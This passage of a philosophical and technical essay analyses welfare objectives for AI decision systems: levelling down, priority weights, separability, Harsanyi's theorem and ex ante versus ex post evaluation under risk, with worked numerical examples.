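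A weight of c = 0.1 is safe for ten people, but in a group of twelve the score rises by 0.1 for every unit the best-off person loses. A system could therefore pass its tests on small groups and then start destroying welfare in larger ones. An objective by Eisenhandler and Tzur, which Chen and Hooker discuss, avoids this by dividing the sum of gaps by N, which makes c equal to 1/N and keeps it just below the limit for any group size. But it gives the best-off person very little weight. In a group of ten, a unit counts as 0.1 for the best-off person and 1.9 for the worst-off.

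Above the limit, c determines how far the levelling goes. With c = 0.6 and levels of (5, 7, 9), bringing the third person down to 7 raises the score by 0.4. Bringing the top two down together from 7 to 5 would lower it by 1.6, because the gap between those two is zero and can't shrink. So the levelling stops at (5, 7, 7). In general, lowering the top m people by the same amount raises the score only if c is above 1/(N − m).

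Keeping c below the limit rules out harm that benefits nobody, but it still allows harm for a very small benefit. At c = 0.4 in a group of three, a unit counts as 0.2 for the best-off person and 1 for the middle person. Taking almost five units from the best-off person to give one to the middle person would therefore still raise the objective's value.

### Is levelling down better in one respect?

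The levelling down objection remains even when c is below the limit, because anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to accept that the third person's fall makes things better in one respect.

Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, defends egalitarianism against this charge even in a stark case, where half the people in a world are blind and someone could make everyone equal by blinding the rest. Temkin thinks the objection gets most of its force from the principle that one situation can't be better or worse than another in any respect if it isn't better or worse for anyone. He calls this principle the Slogan.

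He tests the Slogan on two possible afterlives. In one, saints fare better than sinners, as they deserve. In the other, nobody fares worse than in the first, but the sinners fare better than the saints. The Slogan implies that the second is in no way worse than the first. Most people would disagree, because they think there is something bad about mass murderers faring better than saints. If they are right, an outcome can be worse in some respect without being worse for anyone, and inequality might make an outcome worse in this way too.

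Temkin accepts that a world where everybody is blind is better in one respect than a world where half are, a conclusion his critics find absurd. But he says nobody should blind anyone, because "Equality is not all that matters." He adds that other ideals would also have terrible results if we pursued them alone. Pursuing only utility, for example, would require us to torture an innocent person if enough other people each gained a tiny amount.

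Marc Ramsay defends the Slogan. He thinks we can explain the value of freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights by how they affect people, but we can't do this for equality of outcome. *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* (2001) argues that the levelling-down objection doesn't need the Slogan. It instead distinguishes ideals that tie value to individuals in a particular way from ideals that don't, even when neither kind is about benefiting anyone. Someone who takes this view might accept desert as an ideal and still reject equality.

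I think Temkin removes the quickest argument against equality but doesn't show that equality belongs with desert. A comparison in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes his position harder to accept. Inequality is 16 in (1, 1, 5, 5) and 39 in (3, 7, 10, 15), so an egalitarian who uses this measure has to say that the first is better in some way, although everyone is worse off in it, including the people at the bottom.

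Prioritarians have their own difficulty with the idea that only effects on people count. Temkin, following Ingmar Persson, argues that if we can give the same benefit to a worse-off or a better-off person, prioritarians say that helping the worse-off person improves the world more, even though either person would gain the same amount. Persson also argues that levelling down is better in one respect on the prioritarian view, because it raises the average moral value of the benefits that remain. Weber (2014) replies in *Prioritarianism* that prioritarians care about the total moral value of benefits, not the average, so a higher average is no more a problem for them than a rise in people's average height. This reply seems right to me.

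If c is below the limit, none of this changes which outcome the system chooses. It matters more if someone also monitors inequality as a separate target, because levelling down reduces measured inequality whatever the value of c.

Weber describes how a loosely defined priority rule can level down in two steps. A programmer might give priority to the worse-off by multiplying each person's gain or loss by a factor based on that person's level before the change. Suppose the factor is 1/w². Moving from (5, 5, 9) to (4, 8, 5) then has a positive score of −0.04 + 0.12 − 0.05. Moving from there to (5, 5, 5) also has a positive score, about 0.06 − 0.05. The system approves both steps and so levels down. Under the curve g(w) = −1/w, whose slope is 1/w², the first step has a negative score because each successive unit of a gain counts for less. A system should therefore compare scores for whole outcomes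 instead of applying a fixed weight to each change.

### People the choice doesn't affect

Two people can both be at 10, or one can be at 8 and the other at 13. A third person is at z either way. With b = 2 and c = 0, the scores are:

- at z = 20, 60 for (10, 10, 20) and 57 for (8, 13, 20)
- at z = 1, 23 for (10, 10, 1) and 24 for (8, 13, 1)

So the third person's level reverses the choice, even though the choice doesn't affect that person. When z is 1, the minimum is 1 in both options, so b has no effect. A single very badly off person whom the system can't help removes the extra priority from everyone else, however large the group.

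The inequality term also makes the ranking depend on the third person, but in the opposite direction. With b = 0 and c = 0.2, the unequal pair scores higher at z = 20 (36.2 to 36) and the equal pair scores higher at z = 1 (17.4 to 17.2). The unequal pair has one more unit in total, which narrows the two people's combined gap with someone far above them but widens it with someone far below.

Total utilitarianism ranks the unequal pair higher at every z, because its total is 21 and the equal pair's is 20. The sum of logarithms also ranks the unequal pair higher at every z. A more sharply bent curve, such as −1/w, ranks the equal pair higher at every z. A prioritarian has to choose a curve, but after that the third person's welfare doesn't affect the ranking. Maximin ranks the equal pair higher at z = 20 and ranks the two pairs equally at z = 1.

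The main argument for ignoring the third person comes from Parfit. He objected to average utilitarianism because it makes the case for having a child depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, and research in Egyptology can't be relevant to that decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same argument to fixed groups, where the unaffected person might live on Mars. It also gives a practical reason for separability, since it lets a decision-maker leave out everyone the choice is sure not to affect. With b above 0, a system deciding between two patients may need information about the lowest welfare level in the whole population.

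Egalitarians reply that they care about relations between people. The encyclopedia describes a case of Temkin's in which space travellers can send a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose people would benefit from it. In one version, the planet's people are much better off than everyone else in the universe, and in the other they are much worse off, but their own level and their gain are the same in both. Temkin thinks the travellers should be willing to sacrifice more in the second version. Prioritarians can answer that the gain is equally valuable in both, and that in the first version we merely regret being unable to send the asteroid to people at a lower level.

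Buchak, who defends weights by rank in *Relative Priority*, replies instead that "better" always means better for a particular group. In the example above, (10, 10) is better for the two affected people at every z, by 40 to 37. What is better for all three can depend on z, because the third person belongs to that group. So we have to decide whose good we are trying to bring about. She notes that we already face this choice between our families, our countries and humanity.

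A designer might take this as permission to score each choice using only the people it affects. With T + 2·min, that can produce a circle:

- (10, 10, 1) beats (8, 13, 1) by 40 to 37, counting only the first two people.
- (8, 13, 1) beats (9, 12, 0.8) by 24 to 23.4, counting all three.
- (9, 12, 0.8) beats (10, 10, 1) by 23.4 to 23, again counting all three.

It is safer to fix the group in advance, such as all the patients of one hospital, and use it for every comparison. The ranking is then consistent, though unaffected members can still influence it.

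### Why only prioritarian rankings pass every condition

Adjusting b and c cannot remove the influence of unaffected people while keeping the other conditions, because only prioritarian rankings meet all five conditions from the first section. For three or more people, separability and continuity together mean that the ranking can be scored by a sum with one term per person. Anonymity means that every term uses the same function of welfare. Strong Pareto makes that function rise with welfare, and Pigou–Dalton makes it rise more slowly at higher levels of welfare, which gives the prioritarian formula.

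The objective T + b·min − c·I meets every condition except separability when c is above 0 and below the limit. If c is 0 and b is positive, it also fails Pigou–Dalton.

A designer can instead give up continuity and keep separability, but most known rules of this kind, such as leximin, give some people absolute priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an exception that ranks outcomes by one prioritarian curve and breaks exact ties with a second. This rule avoids absolute priority, but exact ties are so rare that it would hardly ever differ from ordinary prioritarianism.

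The choice is between a formula that ignores unaffected people and one that counts relations between people. I find the Egyptology argument convincing for people who never interact, but it is weaker for people who share a hospital or a school, where it seems reasonable to compare how patients or pupils are doing.

### Compromises that no weights select

The running example had three serious options, A (10, 10, 10), B (2, 20, 20) and C (7, 12, 17), and the system chose C under some weights. Suppose we replace C with a slightly worse compromise, E, at (5, 12, 19). With c = 0, the scores are 30 + 10b for A, 42 + 2b for B and 36 + 5b for E. E beats B only when b is above 2, and beats A only when b is below 1.2. No value of b satisfies both conditions, so the system never chooses E.

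We can see why by plotting each option as a point, with its total on one axis and its lowest level on the other. A is at (30, 10), B at (42, 2) and E at (36, 5). The point halfway between A and B is (36, 6). As with C earlier, E can win only if it scores higher than the halfway point, and it never does because it has the same total and a lower lowest level.

Mathematicians describe this with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. Outcomes with the same score under T + b·min lie on a straight line. If we slide that line outwards as far as the options allow, it touches the hull at a corner or along an edge. E lies inside the line from A to B, so the sliding line never stops at it. C was at (36, 7), outside the line from A to B, so some weights could select it. Adding an inequality term doesn't help E, because its inequality is 28, while that of the point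 halfway between A and B is only 18.

The sum of logarithms does rank E first, at about 7.04, compared with 6.91 for A and 6.68 for B. The halfway outcome, (6, 15, 15), would score 7.21 if it were available, well above the average of A's and B's scores. A curved score can rank the halfway outcome above both extremes, and E's score falls between A's and the halfway outcome's.

Someone who prefers E is not being inconsistent. Moving from B to E gives up six units of total welfare to raise the minimum from 2 to 5, or two units for each unit gained at the bottom. Moving from E to A would give up another six to raise the minimum from 5 to 10, or only 1.2 units for each unit gained. A person who accepts the first trade and refuses the second gives more priority to the worst-off person when that person is very badly off. Many people think that way, and a fixed b can't represent that preference.

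The gap is mainly a problem when the options are few and far apart. If the system can divide a resource finely enough to produce the halfway outcome (6, 15, 15), anyone who accepts the formula will prefer that outcome to E, since it has the same total, a higher minimum and less inequality.

Researchers who train systems on several goals at once face the same limit. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with three decision policies, none of which beats another on every goal. Weighted sums can find only the first and third, although the second has the highest value. The paper's alternative, Tchebycheff scalarisation, measures how far each option falls short of the best available result on each goal and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In our example, the best total is 42 and the best minimum is 10. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is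 12 for A, 8 for B and 6 for E, so the method picks E.

The drawback is that the ranking now depends on which options are available. Adding the option (0, 30, 30) raises the best total to 60. The largest shortfall becomes 18 for B and 24 for E, so B ranks above E although neither has changed. A social welfare function avoids this because it scores each outcome separately.

Curved objectives are stable in this way but may be harder to train. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an objective based on the logarithm of a product isn't confined to the convex hull, but in its experiments nonlinear combinations made PPO, a widely used training algorithm, perform worse. *FairDICE* (2025) cites theoretical results showing that smooth concave objectives are tractable to optimise. Together these suggest that the difficulty comes from the training method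 rather than the curved objective.

### Large gains for people who are already well off

Suppose three people have welfare levels of (5, 50, 100), and every unit the system takes from the first person lets it give four to the third. With b = 2 and c = 0, each exchange lowers the score by three points and raises it by four. The system repeats the exchange until the levels are (0, 50, 120) and the score has risen from 165 to 170. If the welfare scale continues below zero, the system keeps going. In general, when c is 0, the objective permits taking one unit from the worst-off person whenever the others together gain more than 1 + b, however well off they already are.

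Robert Nozick called a being a "utility monster" if it gains so much more from resources than everyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. A positive b means the monster must gain more to justify giving it resources, but a large enough gain still justifies it. An inequality term raises the required gain further. In this example, the exchange is a tie at c = 0.1, and the objective rejects it at any larger c.

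With the sum of logarithms, a gain counts for less the better off the recipient already is. To make up for one person's fall from 5 to 4, someone at 100 would have to rise to 125. The required gain grows as the first person falls further, and no finite gain can make up for a fall to zero. The curve −1/w gives stronger protection because it levels off toward zero as welfare rises. A fall from 5 to 4 lowers the total by 0.05, while a person at 100 can add at most 0.01, however much they gain. No single utility monster starting at 100 could therefore justify the loss, though six people at that level could do so together if they all gained enough.

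The additive form ignores how rich the gainers are. Buchak thinks that intuitions about whether this is a fault often confuse welfare with resources. A daily sandwich matters more to someone who is always hungry because it adds more to that person's welfare. For a fair comparison, she imagines the same person with enough to eat, a low-paid job and a minor ailment. Improving this life by as much as the sandwiches would improve the hungry one would take a very large change, perhaps a cure and a drastic rise in pay. She finds it hard to believe that the sandwiches matter more than that change.

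Her test concerns one person in two possible situations. When two people compete, she does give priority to the worse off. Designers who still think absolute levels matter can use what she calls hybrid prioritarianism, which applies rank weights to curved values. With logarithms and b = 2, someone at 100 would have to rise to about 195 to make up for the worst-off person's fall from 5 to 4.

Maximin never accepts a loss for the worst-off person, which is also a drawback. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darsh and everyone in some group have the same serious chronic illness, and Darsh also gets tension headaches. A pill can either stop his headaches from becoming slightly worse or cure everyone in the group of the illness. Leximin requires giving the pill to Darsh, whether the group has one member or thousands, and so does maximin if he is the worst-off person. T + b·min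 favours curing the group when the group's total gain exceeds 1 + b times Darsh's loss, which is surely the better verdict.

### Two people tied at the bottom

As noted in the previous section, helping only one of two people tied at the bottom gets no extra weight. If one of the worst-off people in (2, 2, 20) rises to 5, the minimum stays at 2, so maximin counts this as no improvement. Under T + b·min, (2, 5, 20) and (2, 2, 23) tie at every value of b, so an objective meant to favour the worst-off ranks helping one of them no higher than giving the best-off person the same gain.

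This can lead a system that decides one step at a time to a worse result. Suppose that at each step it can give three units to one of the people at 2 or four units to the person at 20. With b = 2 and c = 0, the first choice scores 31 and the second 32, so the system helps the richest person. It makes the same choice at the next step, which leads to (2, 2, 28) and a score of 36. Helping the two poorest people in turn would have led to (5, 5, 20) and a score of 40. To find that result, the system has to plan both steps together, because the minimum doesn't rise until the second step.

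Raising one of the people at 2 to 5 leaves I at 36, while raising the person at 20 to 24 increases it to 44. If c is above 0.125, the inequality term therefore makes the system help one of the poorest people at the first step, even without planning ahead. The sum of logarithms needs no correction, since it increases by 0.92 with the rise from 2 to 5 and by only 0.18 with the rise from 20 to 24.

The same problem affects a rule that *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as regularised maximin. It gives the lowest level a weight of 1 and every other level a small weight ε, so it ranks outcomes as T + b·min does with b = 1/ε − 1. Even at ε = 0.01, where b is 99, helping only one of two people tied at the bottom counts for no more than helping the richest person by the same amount.

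### The verdicts side by side

The table assumes three people, with c below 0.5 except in the first row.

| Test | Total utilitarianism | Sum of logarithms | Maximin | T + b·min − c·I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (5, 5, 9) to (5, 5, 5) | rejects | rejects | tie | approves if c is above 0.5 |
| (10, 10, z) or (8, 13, z) | second, at every z | second, at every z | first at z = 20, tie at z = 1 | first at z = 20, second at z = 1 (b = 2, c = 0) |
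| A, B or E | B | E | A | never E |
| Worst-off person falls from 5 to 4, person at 100 gains | approves if the gain is above 1 | approves if the gain is above 25 | rejects | approves if the gain is above (1 + b + 2c)/(1 − 2c) |
| Give 3 units to one person in (2, 2, 20) | tie between poorest and richest | one of the poorest | tie | tie if c = 0, one of the poorest if c is above 0 |
| Conditions it fails | Pigou–Dalton | none | Strong Pareto, Pigou–Dalton, separability | separability, and Pigou–Dalton if c = 0 |

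## When outcomes are uncertain

An AI system can rarely predict the exact outcome of its choice. If it can estimate how likely each outcome is, it can apply an objective in two ways. Ex post evaluation scores each possible distribution of welfare, then averages the scores, weighted by probability. Ex ante evaluation first calculates each person's expected welfare, which is the probability-weighted average of their possible welfare levels, then scores the distribution of those expected levels as if it were certain.

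When outcomes are uncertain, a system can score each outcome and then average the scores (ex post), or average each person's welfare across outcomes and then score the result (ex ante). The order makes no difference for total welfare, but it can matter once the objective includes the minimum, an inequality term or a curve applied to each person's welfare. Suppose a system can put two people at 4 for certain, or toss a fair coin that puts one at 10 and the other at 0. Under total welfare plus the minimum (T + min), the sure option scores 8 + 4 = 12 either way. The coin leads to (10, 0) or (0, 10), each scoring 10 + 0 = 10, so its ex post score is 10. Each person's expected welfare is 5, so its ex ante score is 10 + 5 = 15. The sure option therefore scores higher ex post, and the coin scores higher ex ante.

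Both verdicts are awkward. If people want whatever gives them more expected welfare, an ex post system refuses a gamble that everyone wants. This violates what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Ex Ante Pareto, the condition that a gamble is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. An ex ante system takes the gamble, even though the outcome will score 10 however the coin lands and refusing would have scored 12. This violates State Dominance, the condition that an option is better if its outcome is better whatever happens.

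Changing the weights doesn't remove the conflict. Any continuous objective that ranks (5, 5) above (10, 0) must also prefer some outcome that gives both people slightly less than 5 to (10, 0). Both people then have higher expected welfare from a coin flip over who gets 10 and who gets 0, but the objective ranks the sure option higher whichever way the coin lands. Under T + min, this happens whenever the guaranteed welfare level is between 3.33 and 5.

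A different coin toss, which puts both people at 10 or both at 0, gives each person the same chances as before but scores 15 under either method. The two methods agree in this way for the weighted form in general. If everyone is at the same level w, T + b·min − c·I equals (N + b)·w, so averaging the scores amounts to averaging e, the equal level that would be as good as each outcome. An ex post system with this objective therefore respects a unanimous wish as long as everyone is sure to end up equal. A system with a prioritarian curve may not respect it. If g is the square root, the shared coin toss averages 1.58 per person and a sure 4 gives 2, so the system refuses the toss, even though it gives each person an expected welfare of 5 and both are sure to end up equal.

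### A coin toss for an indivisible good

The economist Peter Diamond published the best-known case for ex ante evaluation in 1967. In it, two people have an equal claim to a good that can't be divided. Whoever gets it will have a welfare of 10, and the other will have 0. We can give it to the first person or toss a coin for it.

Under T + min, giving the good to the first person and tossing a coin for it both score 10 ex post. Ex ante, the first option still scores 10 but the coin toss scores 15. Many people agree that the coin toss is better, because it gives both people a chance. An ex post objective can't take this into account, and a system that breaks ties by the order of a list will favour whoever comes first on it. If the good would do slightly more for the first person, raising them to 10.1, the system will give it to that person every time. The expected ex post score of a lottery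 is an average of the scores of its possible outcomes, so it can never be higher than the best of them, and a system that maximises this score never has a reason to prefer a lottery.

A defender of ex post evaluation can reply that being passed over without a chance is itself unfair, and that a full description of the outcome should include that unfairness. Flipping the coin then leads to better outcomes. But the objective must now consider how people came to their welfare levels, which none of the formulas so far can do unless the unfairness also lowers someone's welfare.

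Ex ante evaluation also has a problem here, because it can keep the system from ever handing over the good. Suppose the coin lands in favour of the first person and the system evaluates its options again. Handing over the good now scores 10 and tossing the coin again scores 15, so it tosses again, and the same happens after every toss. To avoid this, the system has to treat the first toss as final.

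### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi showed that these conflicts are unavoidable for anyone who departs from a sum. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, two papers of his from 1953 and 1955 set out to build a social welfare function from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of decisions under risk. In that theory, an agent whose preferences between gambles meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if it were maximising the average of some utility function. The second paper contains what economists now call the Social Aggregation Theorem. Its premises, in the strong form that matters here, are:

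1. For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person follows expected utility theory.
2. The social ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory too.
3. The social ranking satisfies Ex Ante Pareto, and if two gambles are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall.

It follows that the social ranking maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of people's utilities, with positive weights. (The weights may differ between people. As *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a forum post, points out, forcing them to be equal takes a further assumption that everyone counts equally.)

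The coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) shows why, assuming for now that a person's utility is the same as their welfare. The toss is as good for each person as (5, 5) for certain, so the two must have the same score by the third premise. The second premise makes the toss's score the average of the scores of (10, 0) and (0, 10), which are equal by anonymity. So (10, 0) must score the same as (5, 5), which means the score can't favour equality or give priority to the worst-off. More generally, the third premise makes the social score depend only on the list of people's expected utilities, and the second requires an even chance of two lists to score halfway between them. Only a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant, always meets both requirements.

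A combined objective must therefore give up at least one premise. The table shows which premises each version keeps, assuming that expected welfare measures how good a gamble is for a person and that c is below the limit set by Strong Pareto. The last column is separability applied to gambles, which means that people who are sure to be unaffected don't influence the ranking.

| Rule | Expected utility for the social ranking | State Dominance | Ex Ante Pareto | Ignores unaffected people |
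|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total welfare | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Prioritarian curve, ex post | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Prioritarian curve, ex ante | no | no | yes | yes |
| T + b·min − c·I, ex post | yes | yes | only if everyone is sure to end up equal | no |
| T + b·min − c·I, ex ante | no | no | yes | no |

According to the encyclopedia, utilitarianism escapes the conflict in the first row only because it violates Pigou–Dalton and treats (10, 0) as no worse than (5, 5). Anyone who already finds that implausible has a reason to doubt one of the premises rather than take the row as a proof of utilitarianism.

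### What the theorem adds up

Harsanyi's sum adds up whatever function represents how good gambles are for each person, and that function need not be welfare. Suppose a sure welfare of 5 is better for someone than an even chance of 10 or 0, because the possible loss of 5 affects how good the gamble is for them more than the possible gain of 5. Ranking the options by expected welfare would then be wrong, since it is 5 for both. The correct ranking uses the expected value of another function, h(w), which increases more slowly as welfare w rises. Harsanyi's premises then lead to the sum h(w₁) + h(w₂) + …, which has exactly the prioritarian form.

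If h is the square root, the coin toss between 10 and 0 is worth 1.58 to each person, the same as a sure 2.5. Both people would prefer a sure 4, so a prioritarian who uses the same square root no longer overrides either person's preference. The theorem therefore rules out priority only if a gamble is exactly as good for a person as its expected welfare, an assumption philosophers call Bernoulli's hypothesis.

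McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, separates two often-confused measures of utility. One natural measure is based on comparing differences, such as judging that someone prefers $1 to nothing more strongly than $11 to $10. The other is based on the person's ranking of gambles. McCarthy cites experiments in which the two measures didn't match. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark based a well-known objection to Harsanyi on this gap, since utilitarians traditionally meant the first measure and Harsanyi's theorem yields the second. Adding up utilities from income involves a similar choice. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) observe in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* that how such a sum ranks income distributions depends heavily on how sharply the utility functions curve, and that thoroughly rational observers can disagree completely about that curvature.

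This solution doesn't work for T + b·min − c·I. Whatever h is, the theorem gives a sum with one term per person, and such a sum satisfies separability. With three or more people, no choice of h can produce an objective with a minimum or a sum of gaps. A designer who wants either has to give up one of Harsanyi's premises, even if people are averse to risk.

In a second argument, Harsanyi asks how someone would rank outcomes if they had an equal chance of being each person in them. Someone who maximises expected welfare would rank outcomes by average welfare, and someone who maximises the expected value of a flattening function h would rank them by a prioritarian score. Buchak keeps the equal chances but rejects expected utility theory, and lets a cautious chooser give extra weight to the worse possibilities, which leads to weights by rank. With three people, b = 1 and c = 0.1, the rank weights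 of 2.2, 1 and 0.8 correspond to someone who gives the one-third chance of being worst-off 55% of the weight in the decision, and the chances of being in the middle or best-off 25% and 20%. So b and c can also express caution behind a veil of ignorance, although this gives people who reject the veil no reason to accept the weights.

### One patient or two

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) use a case involving risk to argue against prioritarianism itself in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*. The encyclopedia gives a numerical version of their case. Anandi is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment, and doctors must choose between two treatments before they know which she will develop. One treatment helps only with the severe impairment and the other only with the slight one.

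| | If severe | If slight | Expected welfare | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.323 |
| Treat for the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.288 |

Treating the slight impairment gives Anandi more expected welfare, and the choice affects nobody else. An ex post prioritarian who values welfare by its square root nevertheless chooses the other treatment. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that Anandi has a good reason of her own to want the treatment with the higher expected welfare, and that prioritarians are not justified in overriding it.

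Their companion case has no uncertainty. Bernard will develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one, and the doctors can raise Bernard from 2 to 4 or Chimwala from 7 to 10. The prioritarian formula gives the same answer here as in Anandi's case. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the cases differ morally, because Bernard and Chimwala are separate people with competing claims, whereas Anandi's possible futures all belong to her.

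T + min makes the distinction they want. For Anandi alone, total and minimum are both her own welfare, so the expected score is 11 for treating the severe impairment and 12 for treating the slight one. With two people, treating Bernard scores 11 + 4 = 15 and treating Chimwala scores 12 + 2 = 14. But the distinction breaks down if we add a bystander at 5, whom neither treatment affects, to Anandi's case. Treating the severe impairment then has an expected total of 10.5 and an expected minimum of 4.5, for a score of 15, while treating the slight one scores 11 + 3.5 = 14.5. The system now chooses the treatment that gives Anandi lower expected welfare, only because it compares her with someone the choice doesn't affect.

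Prioritarians have several answers. One, which the encyclopedia attributes to Adler and Holtug and to Williams, is that priority is meant to settle conflicts between people and doesn't apply when only one person is affected. Parfit proposed combining ex ante and ex post priority. Others accept the verdict because they think a benefit is morally more urgent in a future where the person is badly off, even when no one else is affected. Porter's *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) argues that prioritarianism is a plausible response to the separateness of persons. It may ignore the unity of one person's life, but he doesn't think that straightforwardly counts against it as a view about distributive justice.

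The first answer is the most natural one for a doctor with a single patient, but it is harder to apply to a system that sets policy. Suppose a thousand patients are in Anandi's position and their risks are independent. If the system treats them all for the slight impairment, about 500 will almost certainly end up at 2 and 500 at 10. If it treats them all for the severe one, about 500 will end up at 4 and 500 at 7. This is the choice in Bernard and Chimwala's case, repeated 500 times, although each patient considered individually has Anandi's reason to want the treatment for the slight impairment. A rule that exempts one-person cases needs a way to determine whether this counts as a thousand one-person cases or 500 two-person cases.

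### How much a unanimous wish is worth

Fleurbaey, who defended averaging e in a 2010 paper, thinks unanimity before the outcome is known deserves less respect than it seems to. In the first coin toss, everybody knows that one person will end up at 10 and the other at 0. Both want the gamble because they don't know who will lose, and the eventual loser would refuse it if told the result. An evaluator who cares about distributions already knows which one will result, except for who ends up in which position, and so has no reason to treat it as uncertain. This argument doesn't apply when a risk leaves everyone equal, and in that case averaging e follows people's wishes.

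The argument is strong when someone could in principle find out who will lose, as with a hidden genetic condition. It is weaker when nobody could, because the system would then be protecting the loser from a risk they had good reason to take, even given the best information available to anyone.

McCarthy presses a related objection against egalitarians and prioritarians alike, which is that both must sometimes make everyone's prospects worse to achieve a social goal. He classifies the views by three principles, all of which utilitarians accept:

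- If every person faces the same chances in two gambles, the gambles are equally good.
- Swapping people's places within one of the possible outcomes makes no difference.
- If everyone is sure to end up equal, the better gamble is the one that is better for each person.

The objective T + b·min − c·I, scored ex post, violates the first condition because it ranks a coin toss that gives everyone the same outcome above one that gives people different outcomes. Ex ante evaluation violates the second condition because it ranks Diamond's coin toss above giving the good to one person outright. Ex post prioritarianism violates the third. McCarthy concludes that "ex ante prioritarianism" is a misleading name for a kind of egalitarianism about people's prospects.

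McCarthy rejects even the best defence of priority he can find, which starts from compensation. On this defence, a chance of gain can compensate Anandi for a risk of loss while both are still ahead of her. But if things go badly, the good life she might have had does nothing to improve the one she is living. So someone who evaluates actual lives might be more cautious on her behalf than she has reason to be herself. McCarthy replies that to say the gain compensates her for the risk is only to say that the gamble is good for her, which doesn't explain what makes it good.

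McCarthy also doubts that prioritarianism adds anything to utilitarianism. Any prioritarian ranking of gambles is also a utilitarian ranking on another account of which gambles are good for people. If we have no independent way to tell which account is right, we might as well choose the simpler description, in which the best gamble in a one-person world is the one that is best for that person. But if welfare numbers come with evidence about which gambles are good for people, a designer can't replace that evidence just to make the formula simpler. McCarthy directs this criticism only at views that break the third principle, so it doesn't apply to T + b·min − c·I.

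### When the choice comes after the coin

Ex ante evaluation seems to have one clear advantage in that it never gives everyone worse prospects. It loses this advantage when the system chooses after the uncertainty is resolved.

Suppose the system chooses after a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the options are (4, 4) and (10, 0), and if it lands tails, they are (4, 4) and (0, 10). Each option then leads to a definite outcome, so ex ante and ex post evaluation agree. Under T + min, (4, 4) wins by 12 to 10 either way, so each person's expected welfare before the toss is 4. A plan of always choosing the unequal option would have raised it to 5. The ex ante rule would choose that plan before the toss, but after the toss it favours (4, 4), whichever way the coin lands. The same conflict can arise under any prioritarian curve. It does whenever one person's gain over the equal option exceeds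 the other's loss by so little that the curve still ranks the equal option higher.

An ex ante system could commit itself to the plan and carry it out. After the coin toss, it would give one person 10 and leave the other at 0, knowing who would lose, when it could have put both at 4. That seems to leave little, if any, priority to the worst-off. The system also needs a fixed moment from which to calculate everyone's expectations. The first moment in its model is arbitrary, because a larger model would start earlier. Using the system's own first decision also fails, because if one system handled heads and another handled tails, each would start after the toss and choose (4, 4). Starting from the beginning of time would mean including people who might never have existed.

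The ex post rule ranks the two plans before the toss in the same order as it ranks their outcomes afterwards, even though everyone's expected welfare is lower under the plan it ranks higher.

### Mixing the two

Some economists want an objective that responds to both equal chances and equal results. Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed measures of inequality of this kind in 1997, and Saito later gave axioms for a weighted average of an ex ante and an ex post score. The simplest version here gives a weight of δ to the ex ante score and 1 − δ to the ex post score. With T + min and δ = 0.5:

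| Option | Ex post | Ex ante | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) or (0, 0), by coin | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| (10, 0) or (0, 10), by coin | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |
| (4, 4) for certain | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (10, 0) for certain | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The mixture ranks a shared fate above a fair lottery, and a fair lottery above giving the good to one person outright. Neither pure method produces both rankings, because the ex post score ties the lottery with giving the good outright, while the ex ante score ties the lottery with the shared fate.

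A drawback of the mixture is that it can violate both conditions, while each pure method violates only one. At δ = 0.5 it ranks the separating coin above (4, 4), although (4, 4) would be better however the coin landed. It also ranks (4.5, 4.5), which scores 13.5, above the coin, although everyone's expected welfare is higher with the coin. Like the pure ex ante rule, it recommends tossing Diamond's coin again after the result is known, unless it keeps a record of the first toss.

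### Which gambles a system will refuse

An agent that maximises expected score is an ex post evaluator by default, because it scores each possible outcome and then averages the scores. To make it an ex ante evaluator, the designer must have it calculate each person's expected welfare first and then apply the formula to those values. The order of these steps can determine whether the agent accepts a gamble that everyone affected wants.

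For two people we can say exactly when an expected-score maximiser refuses. Let a fair coin decide which of them gets the higher of two levels, with a gap of d between the levels. Each person then expects the midpoint. The system prefers a sure equal level, even one below that midpoint, as long as the shortfall is less than

d · (b + 2c) / (2·(2 + b))

The acceptable shortfall is 1.67 units per person when d = 10, b = 1 and c = 0, and 2 units when c = 0.1. As b grows, the shortfall approaches half the gap, so a system with a large enough b will give up almost everything people hoped to gain.

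Large populations make the problem worse, because a tiny risk to each person can make it nearly certain that someone will be harmed. Suppose everyone has a welfare of 10, and a treatment would raise each person to 11 but with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of reducing them to 0 instead. Everyone's expected welfare rises to almost 11. Among ten people, the chance that anyone falls to 0 is about 1 in 10,000. Among a million people, it is more than 99.99%, and the expected minimum welfare drops from 10 to nearly 0.

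Under 0.9 × average + 0.1 × min, the treatment scores about 11 for the group of ten, so the system approves it. For a million people it scores about 9.9, less than the 10 they have now, so the system rejects it. The decision changes at around 240,000 people, although each person's prospects are the same at any group size. If one person were already at 0 and beyond help, the minimum would be 0 with or without the treatment, and the system would approve it for everyone else. Under T + b·min, the gain in the total for a million people is so large that b would have to be about 100,000 or more to block the treatment.

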